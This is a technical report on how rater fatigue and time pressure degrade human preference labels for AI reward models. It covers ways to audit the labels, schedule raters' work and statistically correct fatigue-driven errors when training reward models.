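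Audits underestimate the effect of fatigue when tired raters quit early. Suppose 100 raters start a session with 80% accuracy, and by the fourth hour half of them have fallen to 65%. If everyone stayed, average accuracy would be 72.5%. If 40 of the 50 tired raters have gone home, the remaining 60 average 77.5%, and the measured loss is 2.5 points instead of 7.5. Comparing only raters who stay for the whole session does not solve this, because they tend to be the ones who tire least. An auditor should at least report how many raters left and how accurate they were before leaving.

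### Repeat items and swapped sides

Repeat items test whether a rater's own choices change. For example, a developer could show her a set of comparisons at the start of Monday's shift and repeat each one on Thursday, in either the first or the fourth hour, chosen at random. If she matches her Monday choices less often in the fourth hour than in the first, differences between the comparisons cannot explain the drop.

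When an audit repeats an item, the rater may remember her first answer. Williams, Goh and colleagues (2017), in *Deja Vu*, had 402 crowd workers count flowers or Greek letters in ten images, one of which appeared twice. About 90% did not notice the repeat when one image separated the two showings, and 95% did not notice it when six images separated them. Workers who noticed were generally less consistent, perhaps because they doubted their first count. Chatbot responses may be easier to remember. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between showings, preferably with the repeat in a different session.

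Self-agreement is also different from accuracy. In the flower task, workers who gave the same count twice were more accurate, but in the Greek-letter task they were not. A preference rater who starts always picking the longer response will agree with herself every time, so her self-agreement could rise as her judgment gets worse.

A changed answer may also be an improvement. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a person who rated some images again after six months. The ratings seemed to change because the person had become better at noticing errors in how the images represented people, and having fewer images to rate the second time may also have helped.

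Swapping the sides of the two responses on some repeats reveals position habits that ordinary repeats cannot. A rater who always chooses the left-hand response will agree with herself on every ordinary repeat but contradict herself on every swapped one, while a rater who guesses will agree with herself half the time on both. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. That is good consistency for similarity ratings, but on a preference scale with no midpoint, a one-point change can reverse the choice.

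*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking whether a rater's preferences are consistent with each other, which doesn't require repeating any comparisons. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to C. The proposal is theoretical, and the check is weak at catching guesses because someone who chose at random would break the rule in only a quarter of triples.

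### How many repeat items an audit needs

Self-agreement is far from perfect even under good conditions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same response after three days in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Suppose a developer's raters agree with themselves 75% of the time early in a session, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 70%. The number of repeat items needed in each period is

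n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power).

| Fall in self-agreement | Repeat items needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | about 330 |
| 75% to 70% | about 1,250 |
| 75% to 73% | about 7,500 |

If 5% of comparisons are repeats, each period must include 25,000 comparisons to yield 1,250 repeats. At seven minutes each, the 2,500 repeats from both periods would take about 290 hours and cost less than $6,000 at $20 an hour, a small fraction of the $500,000 data contract that Lambert describes.

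Even this audit would miss a lot of guessing. A guess matches the earlier choice half the time, so a rater has to guess on 20% of the repeats to lower her self-agreement from 75% to 70%. An increase in guessing from 5% to 7%, as in the 12-minute number experiment, would lower it by only half a point. Detecting that drop would take more than 120,000 repeats in each period. Showing a comparison twice in the same late period makes the test more sensitive, because either judgment may be a guess, but the rater is also more likely to remember her first answer.

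The results for any one rater are much less precise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true self-agreement is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%. A developer can use 20 repeats to spot a rater who answers at random, but not to tell whether a rater is tired.

### Gold items

Gold items have known answers, so they measure accuracy directly. Because nobody should dispute those answers, developers tend to choose easy comparisons. But in the earlier drift-diffusion example, haste did most of its harm on moderately difficult pairs, which a set of easy gold items would miss. Including several levels of difficulty also helps identify the cause of errors, because frequent mistakes on the easiest items suggest lapses.

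Gold items with a mistake in the last paragraph of a response would test whether raters read that far, since De Langis and colleagues' participants skipped more words near the end. If the correct response is shorter in half of the items and longer in the other half, the auditor can also see whether raters who choose wrongly tend to pick the longer response.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used pairs of identical responses as another kind of check. In preference rating, a rater who calls one of two identical responses "much better" has probably not read them. If the scale has no tie option, her choices on these pairs show whether she habitually picks the response on one side.

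Gold items cannot show whether tired raters judge warmth or style differently, because those questions have no agreed answer. Raters who recognise gold items can also take extra care over them.

### The weight of length

To find out whether raters rely more on length as they tire, an auditor can fit a simple model:

log-odds of choosing the left-hand response = a + (b + c × h) × L

Here L is how much longer the left-hand response is, in hundreds of words, and h is hours worked. The number a measures any habit of choosing the left-hand response, b is the weight of length at the start, and c is the change in that weight per hour. If a is zero, b is 0.2 and c is 0.05, a response 100 words longer wins 55% of the time at the start and 60% after four hours.

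If each rater sees the responses in a separate random order, average response quality is the same at every hour, so the auditor can interpret c without measuring quality. But when raters guess more, the weight of length moves towards zero, which could cancel out a growing bias. A flat result is therefore weaker evidence than a rising one. The same method works for lists, confident tone or flattery, but an auditor who tests 20 features at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm.

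### Very fast responses

A rater who submits a choice after 40 seconds can't have read two 500-word responses in full, but she may not have needed to if the first line of one showed a misunderstanding of the question.

Speed has been a poor guide to quality in the studies that checked it. De Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Both groups read almost the same share of the words. Harder comparisons may have caused both the slow reading and the disagreement, so this does not show that fast reading is safe. Abdulmumin and colleagues found no link between speed and agreement.

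Experienced people can also be fast for good reasons, like the image checkers and breast-scan readers described earlier, and a fixed speed limit would flag many of them.

Suppose raters give 5% of their labels carelessly, and a speed check flags 60% of the careless labels and 10% of the careful ones. Of every 1,000 labels, it would flag 30 careless ones and 95 careful ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged labels would be false alarms. Comparing each rater with her own usual pace on texts of similar length should reduce this share. A session that is unusually fast for her is a reason to check her answers on gold and repeat items. Raters who know about the check can defeat it by leaving the page open before they submit.

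### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues' study shows that an auditor can learn a lot from public data collected for other purposes. They used PRISM and a dataset on harmful requests from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses on a slider with a hidden score from 1 to 100, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts. Each person saw the prompts in a separate random order, and the median session took 65 minutes.

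Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated two very similar items and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Share of pairs rated inconsistently | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap between the two ratings | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

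PRISM's two inconsistency figures, 19.9% and 54.9%, are hard to reconcile because both use the same similarity threshold. The 54.9% comes from an appendix and covers a larger pool of 43,933 pairs. That pool may include different responses to the same prompt, which can deserve different scores. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the 19.9%, only 65 had identical responses.

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them equivalent. On those three, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

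The strictest test used 44 inconsistent pairs from PRISM in which the prompt, response and model were the same. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. One participant rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the rater having no real preference and 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They attributed only four to confusion or careless reading.

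The main alternative to fatigue as an explanation for inconsistent labels is that raters have no settled view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions again months later. A rested rater with plenty of time may likewise have no settled view on whether a greeting deserves a score of 50 or 100, and shorter shifts would not help her form one.

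But we cannot tell from the 44 cases which explanation is right. The researchers inferred the cause largely from the content, and a distracted rater could also have given the greeting three different scores. Some of the repeats may have appeared side by side, because PRISM shows two responses from the same model at every turn after the first. A participant who wanted to choose one of two identical responses would have had to give them different scores.

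Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistency, because it persists among raters who pass attention checks. Li and colleagues had removed the 8 of 108 participants who failed any of three checks, each of which told them to give a rating in a certain range, such as 40 to 60. This rules out people who never read the prompts, but a rater who moved the slider at random on a fifth of the items would still pass all three checks about 60% of the time.

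The 13.2-point difference mentioned earlier is between the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters, who rated content as more harmful, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Part of that gap may come from how they measured consistency. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. By this measure, someone who gives every self-harm prompt 95 looks strict and more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones.

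The earlier figure, that 18.6% of majority verdicts flip when the inconsistent raters are removed, also looks too high. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority view. According to their appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, and removing the inconsistent raters alone changed 11.3% of verdicts. The researchers had also chosen mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the majority.

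A change in 11% of verdicts still matters to a developer who has only five raters per prompt. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so screening applicants on these traits would not solve the problem. These results do not show that the raters were tired. The separate random orders in PluriHarms are well suited to testing whether ratings drift over the 65 minutes, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not test this.

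### The burden of monitoring

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. The burden on raters is harder to estimate. Of the 20 pilot participants who commented on de Langis and colleagues' mouse tracking, eight liked it and seven disliked it, mostly because it slowed them down. The tracking may also change the behaviour it records, because raters who must uncover the text bit by bit cannot skim as usual.

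For the audits described here, a vendor could store only the local hour, the length of each break and two time measurements per comparison. The audits don't require the keystroke and mouse records at issue in noyb's complaints against Scale AI.

False alarms harm raters who can lose their work over a quality score. A rater who expects punishment for an unusual session also has reason to hide it by skipping breaks or leaving the task timer running. Developers can avoid much of this by using audit results to compare shifts and time limits rather than individuals, which is also the comparison the sample sizes support.

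## Work schedules and time allowances

When an audit shows that labels get worse late in a shift or under a tight time limit, the developer can add breaks, shorten sessions or extend the time limits, all of which cost money or slow the work down. Researchers have tested few of these changes on preference raters. Most of the evidence comes from crowd workers, office staff and students, and much of it concerns how people felt rather than how well they judged.

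### Breaks, session limits and night work

*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested very short breaks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers rated Wikipedia articles, decided which entries in a database to merge, or identified the subjects of images. For each task, 30 people had no breaks, 30 got a comic to read, and 30 got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings. Each queue held at least an hour of work.

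The breaks mainly changed how long people stayed. The regression results imply that workers who got the comic rated about 4.6 times as many Wikipedia articles as those without breaks, and workers who got the game about three times as many. Only the comic helped in the merging task, and in the image task the game roughly halved how much work people did. Accuracy did not change significantly in any task.

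Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015), in *And Now for Something Completely Different*, followed this up by giving workers a dice game or an instalment of a story about every ten minutes. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, more workers stayed on the Wikipedia task, but accuracy again did not change. The two studies share researchers and tasks, so they do not independently confirm each other.

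Keeping workers longer could harm the labels if people who would otherwise have stopped continue working while tired. It could also hide a benefit of breaks, because if breaks retain the most bored workers, equal accuracy means that those workers did better than expected.

Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022), in *Give me a break!*, combined 22 samples, totalling 2,335 people, to study breaks of up to ten minutes. Breaks reduced fatigue by 0.35 standard deviations and raised vigour by 0.36. They improved performance by 0.16 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37. For breaks after cognitive tasks, which most resemble rating, the estimated effect on performance was −0.09, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.20.

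Longer breaks were associated with larger gains in performance, and Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes of rest to recover from demanding work. But the shortest breaks, of 8 to 10 seconds, were in laboratory memory tests, while in some workplace studies people exercised for ten minutes. The type of work or break could therefore explain the pattern. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break restored performance completely.

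Raters might skip optional breaks. Van der Veeken (2021) found in *Conversation Workflows with Micro-breaks in Conversational Crowdsourcing* that crowd workers took fewer breaks than they wanted. Paying raters for breaks removes one reason to skip them.

The case for a strict session limit is weaker. The breast-scan readers and airport screeners described earlier still performed well in longer sessions when they could choose their own breaks. A limit also reduces raters' income and covers only the hours one vendor can see. Many data workers have another job, so a rater who reaches her limit may log on elsewhere.

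Avoiding night work has better support, since people had far more lapses of attention on the first night of simulated shift work than during the day. A vendor with raters in several countries can hold each batch until it is daytime where the raters live, though this causes some delay. For raters with day jobs, a midnight cutoff would do less harm than a ban on evening work and would still prevent work in the early morning, when performance is worst.

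### Varied tasks and disturbing material

If monotony causes attention to decline, switching between tasks should help. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suspect that their game failed in the merging task because it was too different from the work, making it harder to switch back. Alternating comparisons with written critiques would be a smaller change, but nobody seems to have tested it on preference raters. Feedback has stronger support, at least from the laboratory experiment with students described earlier, but a vendor would need gold items to provide it.

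The main reason to give raters rest after disturbing material is their own wellbeing. In three studies of nurses and call-centre staff that Albulescu and colleagues analysed, breaks reduced fatigue by 0.46 standard deviations, with a wide interval from 0.05 to 0.86. None of these studies tested whether rest prevents the shift towards emotionally supportive responses that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose. A vendor can group disturbing comparisons into short sets, each followed by a break, but should vary when the sets come. If they always came last, raters would judge the most sensitive prompts when they were most tired.

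### Sending work to the least tired rater

Software could also send each item to the person most likely to judge it well at that moment. For a master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) built a system that ranks annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue. Mortágua tested it with three groups of 30 simulated annotators on five datasets, including handwritten digits and wine quality. Simulated fatigue began after 50 labels within two consecutive work periods and increased with every 20 labels after that. Each step lowered accuracy by 2% in one version and 4% in another. Mortágua found no data on which to base these numbers.

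In the 2% version, the annotators produced about 37% more correct labels than under a system that considered only past accuracy. The accuracy of the models trained on those labels rose by about 2.5%.

These gains are weak evidence about real raters, because the system had the rule by which its simulated annotators tired. The simulation also assumed extreme fatigue. An annotator who did all 408 labels in two periods would lose 36 percentage points, far more than the drops that Hata and colleagues measured in real image workers. Sharing the day's 816 labels equally among 30 annotators would have prevented all the simulated fatigue without measuring it, because each would have done about 27 labels and fatigue began at 50.

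### Time limits and pay

A flat time limit is tightest on the comparisons that need the most reading. At 250 words a minute, a five-minute limit leaves 3.4 minutes for checking and deciding when two responses total 400 words, but only 12 seconds when they total 1,200. A developer can instead base the limit on the length of the text and add a fixed allowance for checking. Raising the average time from five minutes to seven would add about $0.67 per label at $20 an hour, or $6,700 for 10,000 labels.

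Removing limits may go too far, since workers in the document-relevance experiment did better with limits than without. A generous limit that raters can extend without losing pay would discourage distraction while leaving enough time for hard cases.

Dividing the task may also help. *Break It Down* (2015) compared whole arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks with the same tasks split into small steps. The split versions took longer overall but produced better results, and interruptions may have disrupted them less. A rater could similarly check response A, then response B, before choosing between them.

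Pay per task rewards haste, as the drift-diffusion example showed. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research showing that low piece rates make it hard to earn a living wage, and that people who post tasks can refuse to pay for work they dislike. Hourly pay removes the direct reward for speed, but the vendor then pays for slow work and may respond by setting time targets, as managers at GlobalLogic reportedly did with hourly-paid raters. No published experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of pay for preference rating.

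### Keeping fatigue separate from content

No schedule will prevent every lapse, but giving each rater the prompts in a separate random order will, on average, keep lapses from falling mostly on the same prompts. In the earlier example with medical prompts at the end of the shift, spreading the lapses evenly was enough to restore the correct ranking of responses.

Random ordering can still put too many important items late in a session. If 20 safety comparisons get one label each, there is a 6% chance that at least 14 of them fall in the second half. Software can avoid this by dividing each session into blocks and giving every block an equal share of the safety items. If each comparison gets two labels, one rater can judge it early in a session and another can judge it late. This balances the pair of labels and lets the developer continually measure how much late judgments differ from early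 ones.

Mixing topics has little downside except delay, because the vendor must first collect prompts on several topics. The benefit may be small, since reversing one reader's case order did not help in the English breast-screening trial.

### Three quick judgments or one slow one

A developer could accept hasty judgments and buy more of them. In the drift-diffusion example, a quick judgment of a moderately different pair is right 73% of the time and a slow one 88%. If three quick raters make independent errors, their majority is right

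0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 ≈ 82%

of the time. Their combined decision time is about the same as for the slow judgment, so the slow judgment is better value. The difference grows once reading time is included. If reading takes each rater four minutes, a slow decision one minute and a quick decision 18 seconds, three quick judgments take 12.9 minutes and one slow judgment takes five.

Even 82% is optimistic, because raters often make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five or six ratings was right 80.6%. If the sentences had been equally hard and the errors independent, the majority of five ratings would have been right about 90% of the time.

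Majority voting also strengthens a bias that raters share. In the head-start example, a single quick rater chooses the longer of two equally good responses 62.5% of the time, and a majority of three quick raters would choose it 68% of the time.

The best case for speed comes from tasks that people can do at a glance. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna and colleagues (2016) had workers label items so quickly that mistakes were normal. Each worker saw the items in a different random order, and a statistical model of response delays helped correct the errors. In an image task, the method was about ten times as fast as ordinary labelling, with equal precision (the share of selected images that were correct). But it missed more of the images it should have selected, and 72% of the missed images were atypical.

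Quick votes may therefore work for questions such as whether a response's layout is messy. They work poorly for the ibuprofen comparison, because the mistake is an unusual detail in an otherwise normal answer, and raters who skim are all likely to miss it.

### AI that helps raters check

An AI assistant could save a hurried rater time by finding evidence or pointing out errors. Jain and colleagues tested several versions. Their AI checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was lowest, and people did better than the checker on those 280. The researchers compared the results on these sentences when raters saw different parts of the checker's work.

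Showing raters search results and quoted evidence without a verdict raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that seeing an AI model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but gave no significant gain when it was wrong.

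The benefit can also disappear with practice. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the uncertain sentences, evidence alone no longer helped raters, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied time pressure, which Jain and colleagues did not do. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice, with a time limit on half of the images. The advice improved accuracy overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. But reliance on the advice, measured from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it fully), rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, wrong advice overturned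 a correct initial judgment. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Evidence on when to show AI advice is mixed. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites findings that people rely more on AI when they have had little time to look at a case themselves, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites a study in which people with more time accepted AI recommendations more often. In another study it cites, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, if they saw the advice before making a first decision. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a diagnosis were better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting correct advice.

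The safest way to collect preference labels is probably to record the rater's own choice first, then show her evidence without a verdict and let her revise. This takes longer, but the developer keeps a human judgment that the AI has not influenced.

AI assistance also changes how much time raters need. Jain and colleagues got their best overall accuracy, 91.3%, by accepting the AI's verdicts when it was confident and sending the rest to people who could see its evidence. Raters completed about 25 sentences an hour on the full set but about 14 on a set of less certain ones, though reading the AI's output may explain some of the difference. A company that uses AI for the easy items but keeps its old time limits will rush raters on the hardest ones.

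### A sample four-hour shift

The schedule below assumes that the rater has slept normally, earns an hourly wage and can stop early. Any set of disturbing comparisons comes just before one of the three breaks, chosen at random.

The breaks take up 50 minutes, or 21% of the shift. If fatigue causes only random error, the breaks make up for the lost rating time only if they cut lapses from more than 15% of comparisons to 5%, a far larger change than in the 12-minute number experiment. There is a stronger case for breaks if tired raters make directional errors, which extra labels cannot fix. The raters' well-being is another reason for them.

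| Time | Activity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:15 | Two practice comparisons with feedback, kept out of the training data | Evidence from one travel survey that people's first choices can depend on position. The number is a judgment. |
| 10:15–11:00 | Comparisons in a separate random order for each rater, with time limits based on length | Statistical reasoning for the order, and reading speed for the limits |
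| 11:00–11:10 | Break away from the screen | Evidence that breaks reduce fatigue, but not that they improve cognitive work |
| 11:10–11:55 | Critiques and fact checks, with AI-supplied evidence but no verdict | Evidence from one study for the AI help, which may fade with practice. Variety is a judgment. |
| 11:55–12:25 | Long break | Laboratory evidence of full recovery in Mackworth's task. Its use here is a judgment. |
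| 12:25–13:10 | Comparisons, then feedback on gold items | Laboratory evidence for feedback |
| 13:10–13:20 | Break | As for the first break. The timing is a judgment. |
| 13:20–13:50 | Comparisons, including some that other raters judged early in their shifts | Statistical reasoning |
| 13:50–14:00 | Time to finish or flag open comparisons, with no new ones | Judgment |

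## Statistical correction of the labels

If the records show who made each label and when, a developer can estimate how fatigue changed the choices and remove that effect while training the reward model. This can be done with labels the developer has already bought, which better schedules cannot improve. No published study appears to have fitted the full model below to preference labels, although most of its parts have precedents.

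### Adding fatigue to the Bradley–Terry model

The ordinary model gives the left-hand response a probability σ(Δ) of winning, where Δ is its score minus the score of the right-hand response. Adding the scale parameter, written here as α, lets a tired rater's choices become more random:

P(left) = σ(α × Δ)

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the ordinary model assumes a scale of 1 for every rater. A developer could instead set the scale to α = a × e^(−d × h), where a is the rater's starting scale, h is hours on task and d is a rate of decline shared by all raters. With a = 1 and d = 0.09, the scale falls to about 0.7 after four hours. Economists who re-examined fatigue in travel surveys similarly let the scale vary with the position of the question.

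If the rater also guesses on a share λ of comparisons, the formula becomes

P(left) = (1 − λ) × σ(α × Δ) + λ/2

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats guessing and a lower scale as alternative models of an uncommitted rater, but a tired rater may do both. Easy pairs help distinguish guessing from a lower scale, as in the earlier comparison of lapses with a lowered boundary. If a rater guesses on 10% of comparisons, even the best response can win at most 95% of the time.

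The last two terms cover habits:

P(left) = (1 − λ) × σ(α × Δ + s + c × h × L) + λ/2

The number s accounts for a habit of choosing the left-hand side. L is how much longer the left-hand response is, in hundreds of words, and c is how much the weight on length grows per hour. The scores already include whatever weight rested raters give to length, so c measures only the growth. In the simpler audit model described earlier, extra guessing could hide that growth. This model accounts for guessing separately, through the scale and the lapse rate. If raters who lapse usually pick the longer response, the developer should replace λ/2 with a term that depends on length. Otherwise, the model will attribute some of those lapses to growth in the weight on length.

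Suppose response A is truly 1 point better than B, so that rested, attentive raters choose it 73% of the time, and B is 200 words longer. After four hours α is 0.7, λ is 10%, s is 0.2 and c is 0.05. A now wins 61% of the time when it is on the left and 52% when it is on the right. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to these late labels would put the gap at 0.27 instead of 1. If the developer knows the four terms, it can work back to the rested score:

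| Step, with A on the left | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of late labels for A | 61% |
| Remove the guesses: (0.61 − 0.05) / 0.9 | 62% |
| Convert to log-odds | 0.5 |
| Subtract the side habit, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Add back the late penalty for being shorter, 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Divide by the scale, 0.7 | 1.0 |

In practice, no comparison gets enough labels for this calculation, so the developer fits the reward model and the four terms together, using the full formula to predict each label. The developer then discards the terms and trains the policy on the scores alone, which is equivalent to setting α to 1 and the other terms to zero.

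The correction removes bias but can't restore lost information. Even when every term is known exactly, a late label carries about half as much information about the gap as one from a rested rater.

The terms are also hard to measure for one person. With 200 labels on pairs that differ by 1 point, the margin of error on a rater's scale is about 0.3, so a scale of 0.7 is barely distinguishable from 1. A decline that all raters share is much easier to measure, since 2,000 late labels would reduce the margin to about 0.1. A hierarchical model combines individual and group estimates by pulling each rater's estimate towards the group's average, most strongly for raters with few labels. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) used a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model for clinicians' judgments on mental healthcare to smooth the labels while keeping important differences between the annotators.

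### What the labels cannot identify

The developer cannot determine some quantities from the labels alone, however many they buy. Doubling every score and halving every scale leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale of some reference group, such as rested raters, at 1. If the model also allows negative scales, for raters who systematically choose the worse response, reversing the sign of every score and every scale also leaves the predictions unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes this ambiguity in earlier work on adversarial annotators. The developer can determine the correct signs with a few gold items.

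A more practical danger is confusing tired raters with hard items. Suppose raters see medical prompts only at the end of a shift, and the better answer wins 67% of the time. A gap of 1 with a scale of 0.7 fits those labels exactly as well as a gap of 0.7 with a scale of 1, so the developer can't tell from these labels alone whether the raters were tired or the answers were close. If other raters judge the same comparisons early in a shift and the better answer wins 73% of the time, only the fatigue explanation fits.

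Random order makes late comparisons as hard as early ones on average, and overlapping items let the developer check this pair by pair. A reward model can partly make up for missing overlap by generalising between similar prompts, but only if the data connect them. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, nothing in the data puts the scores of poems and code on a common scale. The same problem arises when raters see a topic only late in their sessions.

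The effect of length is harder still to correct, because raters may sincerely like longer answers. If every rater on a project works with a five-minute timer, the labels might show that 100 extra words are worth 0.2 points. That could reflect a real preference, a shortcut that the timer encourages, or both, and the labels would look the same in each case. The hours-on-task term can't separate these explanations, because the timer was running in the first hour too. The developer needs some judgments of the same kind of comparison from rested raters with plenty of time. If 100 extra words are worth only 0.05 points to those raters, the developer can attribute the other 0.15 to the working conditions.

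Such judgments are also the best test of the whole correction. The developer can hold some of them out, train one reward model with the extra terms and one without, and see which model better predicts the held-out judgments.

### Models of rater reliability

An older approach estimates each rater's reliability from how often she agrees with others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method for combining several clinicians' assessments of the same patients. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view, and uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

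The result is a weighted vote. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, and neither answer was likelier beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

so A is the better response with a probability of 80%, although it lost the vote.

Several later models adapt the idea to pairwise comparisons. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes Crowd-BT, from 2013, as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with the true scores and one with every score reversed. Reversing 10% of choices is equivalent to guessing on 20%, so Crowd-BT already contains the lapse term. Other models in the same review give each rater a separate scale or add terms for systematic biases. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates rater quality with formulas that can be solved directly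 at each step, which speeds up fitting.

These models usually give each rater one fixed level of reliability, but fatigue changes it within a day. If a rater is right 95% of the time in the morning and 75% in the evening, a fixed estimate of 85% gives all her votes a weight of 1.7 in log-odds. Her morning votes should get 2.9 and her evening votes 1.1. A developer could fix this by treating her morning and evening labels as if they came from two people, but would then have fewer labels for each.

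Bias that raters share is a worse problem. Suppose four hurried raters and one careful rater judge comparisons in which the longer response contains a mistake. Each hurried rater picks the longer response 80% of the time, and the careful one never does. The longer response then wins the majority vote 82% of the time. A model with no other evidence would score the careful rater as the unreliable one. If the model allows for raters who are wrong more often than right, it would also count her choice of the shorter response as a vote for the longer one.

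*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models understand emotion, estimates each annotator's reliability from pairwise comparisons. It warns that this reliability is a model-based estimate for that task, not an independent measure of accuracy. Only gold items or judgments from rested raters can show whether the majority is right.

### Robust losses and filtering

A developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong can still correct for an assumed overall error rate. If a share ε of the recorded choices are the reverse of what careful raters would have chosen, training can minimise

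[(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded choice − ε × loss on the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss on the correct labels. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied the idea to direct preference optimisation in 2024. The correction works well for random error. In the earlier example, raters guessed on 20% of comparisons, so ε is 10%, and the correction moves the better response's share in the clear pair from 80% back to 88%.

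The correction makes directional error slightly worse, because it strengthens whatever preference is in the labels. When every lapse went to the longer response, the better response in the close pair won only 46% of the time instead of 57%. The correction lowers that share to 45%.

Label smoothing is a milder method. The developer trains towards a target such as 90% for the chosen response instead of 100%. This keeps one mistaken label from pushing the scores far apart, but it also shrinks real differences. Kaufmann and colleagues tried a related approach, setting each target by how strongly four raters agreed. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test mentioned earlier, by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

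Filtering out doubtful labels makes sense when a rater answers gold items at random, but it wastes information when labels are merely worse than usual. The late labels in the four-hour example were still about half as informative as rested ones, and the corrected model uses them.

Filters that depend on agreement with other raters can also remove minority views. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a comforting reply to someone who has lost a job, and 30% prefer practical advice. If the filter discards half of the raters who prefer practical advice as unreliable, the comforting reply's share rises to 82% and its score advantage nearly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.54. The reward model would then be more confident because the developer had removed raters who disagreed.

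A filter on working hours can have the same effect if different people work at different times. Dropping all labels made after 22:00 would remove many raters with day jobs, along with their preferences. It is safer to judge raters by their consistency on repeat items and their accuracy on gold items with factual answers, and to down-weight sessions rather than people. Before discarding any labels, the developer should check whether they lean one way on questions of taste.

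### Response times as a measure of strength

A label records which response a rater preferred, but not by how much. Several recent methods estimate the strength of the preference from the rater's response time, since people usually decide faster when one option is much better. These methods build on the drift-diffusion model, in which v is the difference in value between the two responses and b is the decision boundary, the amount of evidence needed to make a choice.

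*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* starts from a simple ratio. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, then

average choice / average decision time = v / b

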